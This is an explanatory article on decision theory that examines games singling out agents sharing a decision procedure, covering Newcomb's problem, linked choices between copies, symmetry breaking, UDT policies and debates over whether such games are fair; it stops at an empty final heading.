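# Games that single out agents who share a decision procedure

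## Predictors, copies and linked choices

In most textbook decision problems, the outcome depends on things like the weather or dice, which are unaffected by how the agent reasons. In a smaller group of problems, somebody first finds out what one particular method of deciding would choose, for instance by simulating an agent who uses it, and then places the prizes according to the result. A player who uses the same method will choose as the simulated agent did, while any other player can work out what that agent chose and may be able to profit from it. These games raise the question of whether losing one counts against the method, or whether somebody could build such a game against every method.

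A *decision problem* consists of a set of available actions and a rule that fixes the outcome. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the usual way to represent one, as a table of possible states of the world, possible acts, and the outcome of each act in each state. The states have to be independent of the acts. This condition is easily met when the state is whether it will rain tomorrow, but it is much less clear that it is met when the state is someone's prediction of the act.

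A *decision procedure* is a fixed method that takes a description of a situation and returns a choice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out an oddity in how such a procedure's options are compared. In a deterministic world, a deterministic procedure will return exactly one choice. Comparing that choice with the alternatives requires imagining a world in which the procedure does something it does not in fact do, and it is not obvious what else in that world should change. Rival theories of decision differ largely in how they answer that question. Several agents can run the same procedure, just as many calculators can run the same addition.

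The *predictor* is a stock character who reliably predicts agents' choices and sets up the game based on those predictions. Online discussions usually call it Omega, and Arbital's *Logical decision theories* introduces it as an "alien philosopher-troll". By convention, Omega tells the truth about the rules. It may make its predictions by picturing the agent mentally, working on scratch paper, or running the agent's procedure on a computer.

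### How the theories weigh an act

The main theories share one formula. To score an act *a*, go through the possible outcomes *o*, multiply the probability that *o* comes about if the agent does *a* by the value of *o*, and add up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent then takes the act with the highest score. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) argues that decision theories differ only in how they interpret "if" when considering what would happen if the agent took a given act.

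In *causal decision theory* (CDT), the probability of an outcome depends on what the act brings about, and not merely on what the act is evidence for, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. A CDT agent therefore lets the effects of the act vary and holds the rest of the world fixed.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of each outcome given an act. For each available act *a*, an EDT agent supposes it has learned that it did *a* and works out what else it would then expect to be true. It picks the act that would be the best news.

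*Logical decision theory* (LDT) is a family of theories on which an agent should choose as though it determined the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, and therefore everything that depends on that output. Three versions are relevant here. Two appeared within a week of each other in 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded earlier that year.

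Yudkowsky developed *timeless decision theory* (TDT). His one-sentence version, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement" and extends this to every other instance and simulation of the computation.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) comes from Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, written before the theory had its name. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009. Dai imagines an agent that knows its own source code S and has received an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data. For each possible output, the agent works out what would follow if S returned that output given X, and it returns the output whose consequences it likes best. It does not first rule out the possibilities that X seems to exclude. In later formulations, the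 agent chooses a whole *policy*, a plan that assigns an action to every observation it might make, and then takes the action the policy assigns to its actual observation.

*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in their 2017 paper, treats the decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent asks which output of that function would lead to the best result.

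### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

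An EDT agent one-boxes. Given that it takes only box B, the box is full with probability 0.99, for an expected $990,000. Given that it takes both, box B is full with probability 0.01, and the expected sum is $11,000.

A CDT agent two-boxes. The predictor has already made its prediction, so the agent assigns the same probability *p* to box B being full whichever choice it makes. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any value of *p*. The predictor can follow this argument too, so the CDT agent usually finds box B empty and gets $1,000.

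An LDT agent one-boxes. It calculates the same expected payoffs as an EDT agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two, but its reasoning is different. It compares a world in which its procedure returns "one box", and a competent forecast of that procedure therefore did too, with a world in which both returned "two boxes". Philosophers have long disputed whether Newcomb's problem is a fair test of these theories.

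### Two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma

The same structure is easier to see without a predictor. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein use the following payoffs, listing the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose that the two players are identical deterministic agents in identical positions, and that both know it. They must make the same choice, so only two of the table's four cells can occur. Either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. Choices that must agree because they are outputs of the same procedure on the same input are called *linked choices*.

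A CDT agent ignores the link. Its own act does not cause the other player's act, so it treats the chance that the other cooperates as a fixed number *p*. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is worth one point more whatever *p* is, so both copies defect and each gets 1. But this comparison relies on the two outcomes in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, and the game can never end in either.

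An LDT agent compares only the two matching cells and cooperates, for a payoff of 2. Each agent cares only about its own payoff and would take the 3 if it could.

The argument doesn't need a perfect match either. Soares and Fallenstein think it is prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is sure to act the same way 90% of the time. With their payoffs, cooperating with such an opponent yields 1.8 on average, and defecting yields 1.2. The two options break even when the opponent matches 75% of the time.

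They also grant CDT one point, that a programmer who can rewrite one of the agents after the copying but before the game should make it defect. Against a copy that still cooperates, the rewritten agent earns 3, entirely at the expense of the copy, whose payoff falls from 2 to 0. The rewritten agent has become an *outsider*, a player whose choice is not linked to the procedure on which the game rests.

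The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are equivalent for the purposes of decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Newcomb's predictor as carrying a "twin" of the agent in its mind.

### Copies, simulations and equivalent programs

Two choices can be linked even if neither causes the other. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Somebody who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows at once what the display on Venus shows, before any signal could have travelled between them. This connection would remain even if the observer already knew the full physical state of both machines but had not done the multiplication, because both displays depend on the same unknown fact of arithmetic. If both calculators also happen to be pink, an LDT agent does not count such a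 coincidence as a link, because repainting one would not change the colour of the other.

The simplest case of linked choices is two exact copies running the same code on the same input. Copies that receive different information, or face different problems, may well choose differently. Identical code is also a fragile basis for cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) discusses a Prisoner's Dilemma between computer programs that can read each other's source code. One of these programs, IsMeBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two IsMeBots earn 2 each, and neither programmer would gain by submitting a different program. But if one program's code has an extra comment, the original IsMeBot defects against it, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

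Simulation links an agent to another run of its own procedure rather than to a fellow player. Omega runs the agent's procedure on a description of the game and arranges the prizes according to the output. When the real agent later runs the same procedure on the same description, it gets the same output. The link holds even if the simulation finished an hour earlier, just as a multiplication gives the same answer each time it is calculated. If the agent's situation matches the simulated one in every detail, it cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. A poor simulation gives a weaker link, and one that runs on different information may give none.

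In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each copy's choice affects the other's payoff. A simulated agent's choice determines the prizes for whoever enters the room later, but the visitor's choice does not affect the simulated agent's payoff. An outsider who enters the room can therefore take the simulated choice as given and respond to it.

The broadest kind of link is between different programs that provably give the same output. Dai's post distinguishes a program that calls the agent's own code, S, from one that calls S′, a subroutine written differently but logically equivalent to S. The agent's choice of output affects both programs. The equivalence can also be partial, with S′ agreeing with S on only some inputs. Commenters on LessWrong later gave simple examples. An agent that converts every dollar amount into yen before reasoning should still be able to prove that its choice matches the original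 agent's. Another agent behaves exactly like the original unless a walrus is nearby, so the two still agree in a room without one.

This last kind of link causes the most trouble in practice. Before the agent knows its own answer, it has to establish that another program will return the same answer on the problem at hand. The commenter with the walrus thought this looked "crazy-hard" in general, though much easier where the two programs really are the same. Yudkowsky's 2009 post lists computations that reason about other computations without simulating them among the gaps in his theory. Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody has a fully satisfactory formal account of what would follow if a procedure returned a different answer from the one it does return. So in the informal cases the links are mostly stipulated as part of the story, which matters because the stipulation also determines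 who counts as an outsider.

### One remark, two claims

In 2012 the LessWrong user drnickbone published *Problematic Problems for TDT*. It describes two games in which Omega first simulates a TDT agent and then fills boxes according to what the simulated agent chose. drnickbone argued that a CDT agent wins more money than a TDT agent in both games, even though the payout depends only on which boxes the player takes. One reader objected that the payout did depend on whether the player used TDT. Someone agreed in reply, adding that if one uses some process X to determine the set-up, then "agents instantiating X are going to be constrained", and that any decision theory "would be at a disadvantage when singled out like this".

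A game *singles out* a procedure, in this sense, when its set-up is computed from that particular procedure, no matter who then plays. The remark conflates two claims that need separate tests.

A shared deterministic procedure constrains its users almost by definition, because a linked player cannot depart from the run that fixed the prizes. This constraint does not always hurt them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the link rules out both the payoff of 3 and the payoff of 0, and a pair of LDT agents who know about it do better than a pair of CDT agents who disregard it. Whether the link hurts depends on whether the game rewards agreeing with one's copy, which favours linked players, or doing what the copy did not do, which favours outsiders.

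The other claim, that no theory escapes, is much stronger because it covers theories that nobody has yet thought of. Other participants in the thread suspected that the trick works with any theory's name in place of TDT, and some compared it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some arithmetical truth unproved. This was still only a suspicion, and one commenter asked for a theorem and a proof, complaining of seeing only "ostensibly plausible informal arguments".

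The word "disadvantage" is also ambiguous. Another participant pointed out that doing as well as one possibly can differs from doing as well as anyone can. The two standards coincide in an ordinary decision problem, but in a game computed from the player's own procedure, the player can make the best choice open to it and still finish behind an outsider who reasons no better.

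## Copies of one agent that must act differently

Sharing a decision procedure can put agents at a disadvantage even when nobody means them harm. Wei Dai found a simple example while checking an assumption he had made about his theory, UDT. Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy then chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options, and nothing if they choose the same one.

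Two friends with a minute to prepare would agree that number 1 takes A and number 2 takes B. Dai was sure of this answer, but he wanted to know whether an algorithm could reach it purely by reasoning about how its own outputs are linked. UDT as he had first described it seemed unable to.

### Choosing an output or choosing a policy

Dai now calls the original version UDT1. It looks for the best output for only the input it has received. S(1) denotes what the procedure S returns on input 1. A copy with the number 1 has to work out what S(2) would be if S(1) were A. The shared code doesn't obviously determine this, because the two inputs differ, so Dai tried both possible answers.

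Suppose first that the other copy would choose A if the agent chose A. Nothing in the game favours one letter over the other, so the other copy would also choose B if the agent chose B, and both options look worthless. Suppose instead that the other copy would choose B if the agent chose A. By the same reasoning, it would choose A if the agent chose B, and both options look worth $10. Either way the agent faces a tie, which it might break by taking the letter that comes first in the alphabet. The copy with the number 2 reasons the same way and breaks the tie the same way, so both choose A and get nothing.

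Dai's repair, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first and compares whole policies. There are four of them.

| Policy | Copy 1 plays | Copy 2 plays | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A on 1, B on 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B on 1, A on 2 | B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie at $10, so the agent still has to pick one arbitrarily. This time that does no harm, because both copies go through the same list and pick the same policy. Each copy looks at its number only after picking, and then plays the letter that the policy gives for that number.

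McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the two versions out as formulas:

UDT1: EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

UDT1.1: EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is one possible history of how the programs that make up the agent's world run, U(E) is how much the agent values that history, and the sum is over all such histories. M, the agent's "mathematical intuition", gives the probability of E if the agent returns output Y on input X or, in the UDT1.1 formula, if it follows policy f. The UDT1.1 formula does not contain X. The agent finds its best policy before it uses its input, then only looks up the output that policy prescribes for that input.

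One reader replied to Dai that UDT1 can win this game if M makes copy 1 certain that copy 2 will return B, and copy 2 certain that copy 1 will return A. Each copy then expects $10 from one letter and nothing from the other, and chooses correctly. But the opposite assignment of letters would have worked equally well, so the choice between the two policies has been built into M.

Dai limited his repair to agents that share both source code and preferences. Another reader imagined a version where Omega destroys copy 1 if the letters match and copy 2 if they differ. Once the copies know their numbers, they want opposite things, and this reader would then choose at random so that the other copy couldn't exploit a predictable choice. The agent also has to choose a policy before it considers its number. If the number has already shaped how it reasons, the two copies are no longer running quite the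 same procedure.

### Copies without numbers

Now suppose that Omega hands out no numbers and puts the copies in identical rooms. With only one possible observation there are only two deterministic policies, A and B, and both fail. Causal decision theory offers no way out either, since two CDT copies would start from the same guess about each other and respond to it with the same letter. The copies can only randomise. If each picks A with probability *p*, independently of the other, they differ with probability

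2*p*(1 − *p*) = ½ − 2(*p* − ½)²

The probability that the two copies act differently is at most one half, which they reach by tossing fair coins. Each copy then expects $5, whereas numbered copies get $10 for certain. The $5 depends on the coins being independent. If each copy draws from a pseudo-random generator and both generators start in the same state, the draws match and the copies win nothing.

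Larger groups are less likely to succeed. Suppose that *n* copies must fill *n* different slots, one each, and that every copy picks a slot uniformly at random. Of the *n*ⁿ equally likely combinations, *n*! fill every slot, so the copies succeed with probability *n*!/*n*ⁿ. That is 50% for two copies, 22% for three, 9% for four and less than 0.04% for ten. Favouring some slots over others lowers the chance of success, because that chance is *n*! times the product of the slots' probabilities, and the product is largest when they are all equal.

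Douglas Hofstadter posed a gentler problem of this kind in his column *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983). A trillionaire named S. N. Platonia writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, who may not confer. If exactly one of them sends a telegram by noon the next day, that person receives a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody receives anything.

Hofstadter had been arguing for what he called *superrationality*. A superrational player assumes that equally rational players facing the same problem will all reach the same answer, and so picks the answer that is best if everyone picks it. Such players cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, for much the same reason as LDT copies do. In Platonia's game, nobody wins if all twenty players send a telegram or if none do, so the best common rule is to send one with probability 1/20. The probability that exactly one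 player sends a telegram is then (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%.

### Agreeing and breaking symmetry

Computer scientists met the same obstacle in networks of identical machines. *Leader election*, a chapter on distributed algorithms, presents a classic result that Dana Angluin published in 1980. Processes in a ring pass messages to their neighbours, and exactly one process has to declare itself leader. If they all run the same deterministic code and start in the same state, they can't guarantee this. The proof shows that processes acting in step remain identical after every round. Since they are in the same state, they send the same messages, so they all receive the same messages and move to the same next state. If one declares itself leader, the others do so in the same round.

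Identical processes can agree more easily than they can act differently. As long as none of them fails, the programmer can write the answer "0" into the code, and every process returns it without exchanging messages.

Exact copies without independent sources of randomness therefore gain nothing from communicating, because each receives the same message it sends. Distinct identities do help, since the processes can use a rule that the smallest number wins, which is in effect what Dai's copies do with 1 and 2. Unequal surroundings also help. In a line of three processes, for example, the middle one can be singled out because it has two neighbours and the others have one.

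Coins help copies far more when the copies can communicate. Two copies can each toss a coin *k* times, exchange the results as *k*-digit binary numbers, and let the copy with the lower number take A. This fails only if the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 1/2ᵏ. They can make this probability as small as they like, but they can't make it zero in a fixed time. According to the chapter, an algorithm that always finished by some deadline, whatever the coins showed, would still work if the coin results were fixed in advance. It would then be a deterministic algorithm of the kind Angluin ruled out.

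### The identifiability problem

A forum post, *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, uses this contrast to object to superrationality and to the theories that generalise it, such as TDT. It compares two games an agent plays with an exact copy of itself. In the penny correlation game, each player chooses heads or tails, and both get one point if they choose the same side. The agent picks heads because it comes first in the alphabet, knows that its copy will do the same, and wins. In the anti-correlation game, both get one point if they choose different sides. Here the agent can expect at most half a point, by choosing at random, and nothing if the two copies' random draws coincide.

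Yet these games are identical except that one player's "heads" and "tails" labels are swapped. Unlike classical game theory, superrational reasoning can analyse the same game differently depending on how its options are named. The post concludes that this cannot be fixed, even in principle, and that theories of this family will yield a less tidy game theory than the classical one.

One commenter objected that the difficulty depends on the players being physically indistinguishable, as far as they can tell, since players who can see their own numbers can settle on an anti-matching policy. The post's author answered that numbered twins needn't act alike in a Prisoner's Dilemma either, so numbering removes the guarantee of matching actions that made copies attractive. This answer seems too quick, because numbered copies still share a policy. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use,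 an agent that picks its policy before reading its number gets 2 from mutual cooperation and an average of 1.5 from having one copy exploit the other, so it would still cooperate.

A commenter with a background in distributed computing denied that the two penny games were the same problem. The commenter argued that one requires agreement and the other symmetry-breaking, which that field treats as fundamentally different, so a method that solves one shouldn't be expected to solve the other. The author replied that relabelling makes no difference classically, which was the point of the post.

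The commenter's distinction explains why copies excel at one game and struggle with the other, but the outcome still depends on how the actions are named. Two copies are certain to output the same word, such as "heads", and whether this helps them depends on what the rules assign to that word for each player. A theory that accounts for the link between the copies' choices must therefore also account for the names. This departs from classical game theory, but it is hard to see it as a mistake in the agent's reasoning, since neither copy had a better choice.

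### Teams that must share a strategy

Game theorists have recently worked out more generally what players lose when they must all use the same strategy. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues study games in which every player receives the same payoff. In their opening example, one group of people needs a ride home and another needs a ride to work. Two identical self-driving taxis score 2 if they split up and 1 if they both go to the same group. The best strategy they can share is for each to toss a fair coin, which gives an average of 1.5. If one taxi tosses a coin, nothing the other does can improve that average.

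Emmons and colleagues prove that a shared strategy is always a Nash equilibrium if no small shared adjustment would improve it. In a Nash equilibrium, no single player can do better by departing from the strategy alone. Suppose, for contradiction, that one player could gain by switching to some action. If all the players who share the strategy move a tiny probability ε towards that action, the chance that exactly one of them acts differently is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more do is of the order of ε², which is far smaller. The benefit of a single switch therefore outweighs the effect of multiple switches, so the small shared adjustment would be an improvement, which contradicts the assumption.

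Players may do better if they depart from the shared strategy together. The taxis would score 2 if one went home and the other to work. Outside some degenerate games, whenever an optimal shared strategy involves randomising, the players can improve on it with a joint change of this sort. When Emmons and colleagues generated games with random payoffs, the best shared strategy they found was randomised in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

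Sometimes copies shouldn't try to break the symmetry. Suppose ten robots each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. They earn 1 if all choose *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. Robots that share a strategy should all choose *a*. If they tried for the larger reward, with each choosing *b* one time in ten and *c* otherwise, they would succeed only about 39% of the time, so the larger reward would have to be about 2.6 for the attempt to be worthwhile.

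Players who reason the same way can also find it hard to agree if they have no shared names for their options. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two players each pick a colour. They get 12 points each if they match on yellow, blue or green, 10 if they match on red, and nothing if they differ. Players with no basis for telling the three better colours apart have to treat them alike. If they chose among those three, they would match only a third of the time and average 4 points, so they should settle for red. Exact copies could do better by both taking blue, the first of the three in the alphabet. They gain here by sharing an arbitrary tie-break, which is also what makes them fail in Dai's game under UDT1.

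Repeated play loosens the constraint. Tewolde and colleagues show that the two players can start by choosing at random among the three better colours. Until they match, each either repeats its own last colour or adopts the other's, with equal probability. Once they match, they keep that colour, and their long-run average payoff is 12. Similarly, unnumbered copies in a repeated version of Dai's game could toss coins until they choose different letters, then keep those letters.

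Tewolde and colleagues also find no sharp distinction between several copies of an agent, separate agents who play symmetrically, and a single agent that forgets it has faced the same decision before. A forgetful agent that had to answer A on one occasion and B on the other would have the same maximum chance of success, one half.

### What an outsider can do

Suppose an outsider who knows how the unnumbered copy reasons replaces its twin. If the copy is going to answer A, the outsider answers B, and both get $10. The copy couldn't have done this itself, because any reasoning that led it to B would have led its twin to B as well. But the outsider's advantage depends on the copy being predictable. If the copy tosses a fair coin, either answer wins half the time, as the theorem of Emmons and colleagues implies.

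In Dai's game the outsider's freedom helps both players, because they win or lose together. In Platonia only one person can win the prize. If an outsider who is certain to send a telegram joins nineteen superrational thinkers who each send one with probability 1/20, the outsider wins when the other nineteen all stay silent. The probability of that is (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%, which is also the chance that somebody wins when all twenty players are superrational. In that case each player has a chance of just under 2%, whereas here the outsider has the full 38% and the other nineteen cannot win.

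## Newcomb's problem, payment by type of agent, and what makes a game fair

Defenders of CDT have complained since the 1970s, before any of the logical decision theories existed, that Newcomb's problem singles out one kind of reasoner. One-boxers usually leave with the million and two-boxers usually don't, so one-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "Why ain'cha rich?", which David Lewis used as the title of a 1981 paper. Two-boxers reply that they chose correctly and that the predictor pays people for choosing badly.

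If the two-boxers are right, Newcomb's problem is no better a test of CDT than a game that pays a million dollars to everyone except CDT agents. Judging their reply requires an account of what makes a game fair.

### Did two-boxers ever have a chance of the million?

Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, credits the two-boxers' reply to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published it in 1978, and notes that Lewis and James Joyce later endorsed it. He first looks for a version of the one-boxers' argument that doesn't beg the question. If one-boxers argue that rational agents maximise their expected return and that one-boxing has the higher expected return, they assume EDT, because they calculate that return from the probability of each outcome given the act. They have a better argument if they start from the fact, which both sides accept, that one-boxers end up richer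 on average, and then claim that the best explanation is that one-boxing is the rational choice.

Wells offers a different explanation. In a game he calls Bluecomb, the boxes are the same, but the opaque box contains the million if an observer who looked at the player yesterday thought the player had blue eyes. Suppose a blue-eyed player takes one box each month and a green-eyed player takes both. The blue-eyed player makes $1,000,000 a month and the green-eyed player makes $1,000, but nobody would conclude that taking one box was wise. The blue-eyed player could have taken another $1,000 each month, while the green-eyed player could not have done better.

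Wells thinks Newcomb's problem works the same way. Suppose the predictor scans players' brains for a neural property, E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Players with E usually find a full box, and players without it usually find an empty one. On this account, two-boxers are poor because they never had the chance to be rich. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, reports the same complaint, which compares the problem to a superintelligence that pays people for believing that the sky is green.

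Yudkowsky and Soares accept that anyone can build a game that rewards a bad method. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. This is usually a terrible way to decide, but it does very well if a reliable predictor rewards exactly the agents who follow it and punishes everyone else. They deny that Newcomb's problem is such a game, because its predictor ignores how an agent reaches its decision. Even an agent who predictably takes one box because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet gets the million. In their words, the predictor "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers". They can see why someone would claim that agents have no control over which procedure they run, but they find it much less plausible that agents have no control over what they do.

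They also think that "this game rewards irrationality" is a weak argument by itself. It may explain why a theory with known faults does well in an odd case. EDT has such a fault, as the *smoking lesion* problem shows. In this imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. An EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, although giving it up protects nobody. An FDT agent smokes in this problem and one-boxes in Newcomb's. To say that it does well in Newcomb's problem only because the game rewards irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

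Yudkowsky's 2010 paper distinguishes the two kinds of case by whether a CDT agent would choose to bind itself in advance. The agent would bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor made its prediction, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box. It would see no point in binding itself to give up smoking, because that has no effect on the lesion. So the two problems differ even by CDT's own standards. Bluecomb resembles the smoking problem, since a green-eyed player who swore to take one box would still have green eyes.

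An FDT agent's choice depends on how the brain scan predicts it. If E merely tends to accompany one-boxing, as the lesion accompanies a love of smoking, an FDT agent would take both boxes. If the scan lets the predictor work out what the player's procedure will return, the prediction and the choice are linked, and the FDT agent takes one box. Wells's explanation fits the first sort of predictor better, whereas FDT's supporters have the second sort in mind. In both cases, a causal decision theorist can still say that the money was either in the box or not before the player chose.

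Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, questions whether two-boxers lack the opportunity, using a type of example from the debate about free will. Jones can press one of two buttons on a machine: M, which does nothing, or O, which pays him $1,000. A neurosurgeon, Black, has put a chip in Jones's brain that detects a certain pattern of activity. The pattern always occurs just before Jones decides to press M, but it can also occur without that decision. If the chip detects the pattern, Black reprogrammes the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M is one-boxing.

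Suppose Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Nobody was stopping him from pressing M, so he had the opportunity to. Black had arranged things so that nobody could press M without receiving the million, and Ahmed infers that Jones had the opportunity to receive it as well. His argument depends on a common view in the free-will debate, that a person like Black, who stands ready to intervene, can remove an agent's opportunities without ever acting. A two-boxer can resist the argument by rejecting that view, or might say that Jones couldn't have pressed M at that moment because his brain didn't show the pattern.

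### Games in which everyone has the same chances

Lewis, who was a two-boxer, had looked for a reverse case, in which EDT agents would be the ones to miss the rich reward, and concluded that there wasn't one. An EDT agent could never be certain that the choice it rejected had the rich reward, because that certainty would make EDT recommend that choice.

Wells thinks Lewis gave up too early. Comparing earnings is a reasonable test when the players have equal opportunities. If a fair coin decides what is in each box and one player still keeps earning more than another, the difference must come from how they choose. Wells therefore built a game in which a fair coin decides the prize but EDT and CDT still disagree.

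In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a coin toss determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. After the toss, a predictor predicts whether the player will pay. The predictor turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and it predicted "free", and turns the light off if the box holds the bill and it predicted "pay". In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light. The player may look at the light before choosing, or spend $2,000 to choose without looking.

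Paying for the box is pointless, and an EDT agent agrees before it sees the light. After seeing it, the agent prefers to pay, whether the light is on or off. If the light is on, paying is evidence that the predictor expected payment, in which case the light can be on only if the box holds the cheque. If the light is off, taking the box for free is evidence that the predictor expected the agent not to pay, in which case the box must hold the bill. Wells gives the EDT agent's expectations for a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

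| | Pay $3,000 | Take for free |
|---|---|---|
| **Light on** | $2,900 | $2,700 |
| **Light off** | −$3,700 | −$3,900 |

The agent will therefore pay regardless of what the light shows, and lose $2,000 on average. It can foresee this, so it spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

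One defence of EDT is that its followers would do equally well if they could bind themselves at the start. Wells replies that CDT agents can't bind themselves either and still do better, so this inability can't explain why only the EDT agents lose. But his game doesn't favour CDT over the newer theories. An agent that picks a whole policy before seeing the light, as in UDT, also takes the box for free and saves the fee.

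Ahmed's *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) defends EDT. It argues that Wells's example can be turned into four different decision problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in all of them. Ahmed also claims to have a case in which CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents and end up worse off. According to Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Ahmed's core complaint is that the comparison isn't like for like, because each agent knows which theory it will follow once it has seen the light, so the two begin with different evidence about what they will do.

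Weatherson thinks this reply would defeat the original argument too. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers expect the opaque box to be empty and one-boxers expect it to be full. If a difference in expectations makes a comparison unfair, one-boxers can't appeal to their higher earnings either. This point about consistency seems right to me, but it doesn't vindicate CDT.

Weatherson also built a game that avoids Ahmed's complaint. A player sees a fair coin land and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon that has predicted the player's strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. The player receives the following amounts.

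| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads, Up** | 40 | 400 |
| **Heads, Down** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tails, Up** | 40 | 28 |
| **Tails, Down** | 0 | 44 |

Any sensible player says Up after heads. After tails, an EDT agent says Down because it expects the demon to have foreseen this and to guess tails, which pays 44. But answering differently after heads and tails lets the demon learn how the coin landed, so the agent gets only 40 after heads and averages 42. Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT says Up after tails as well. The demon then learns nothing about the coin and guesses at random, so the agent averages 127 over the four payoffs for Up.

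If we replace the 400 with a variable *x*, the EDT agent still averages 42, while Gallow's agent averages (108 + *x*)/4, which is less than 42 if *x* is below 60. The theories differ only on what to say after tails, and neither theory's answer depends on *x*. Weatherson concludes that EDT's supporters can't coherently use earnings to argue for their theory. He leaves open whether supporters of theories like FDT can. An agent that chooses a whole policy does take *x* into account and would switch strategies at 60, so this example isn't a problem for it.

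### Successful agents and correct choices

A more basic objection is that an agent's success may not show which choice is correct. Schwarz (2018) makes it in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on the FDT paper. The objection is clearest in a blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares use to show what FDT can do.

A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents who receive her letter pay, since $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. An FDT agent would refuse, so a perfect predictor never sends it the letter. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, and the FDT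 agent refuses even after receiving the letter. It would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%.

Schwarz finds this advice insane. Among agents who have received the letter, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also includes agents who never received a letter. He accepts that this wider comparison makes sense for an engineer deciding what sort of agent to build, but he argues that no one type is best in every case. If somebody offers FDT agents only bad options, the engineer should build another type. Blackmailers would also leave alone a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, so the engineer could build that instead.

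He also has an example in which FDT agents seem to do worse because of a link to someone else. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under FDT, he should therefore have children. A CDT agent with an FDT father does best. He exists because his father followed FDT, but he can stay childless because he doesn't follow it himself.

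One commenter replied that situations where CDT does better are less likely to arise than those where FDT does better. The commenter also argued that no decision theory can stop an environment from penalizing agents for using it, so such penalties can hardly count against FDT. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He preferred to judge theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, but admitted that he couldn't prove this was the better test.

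### Paying by type

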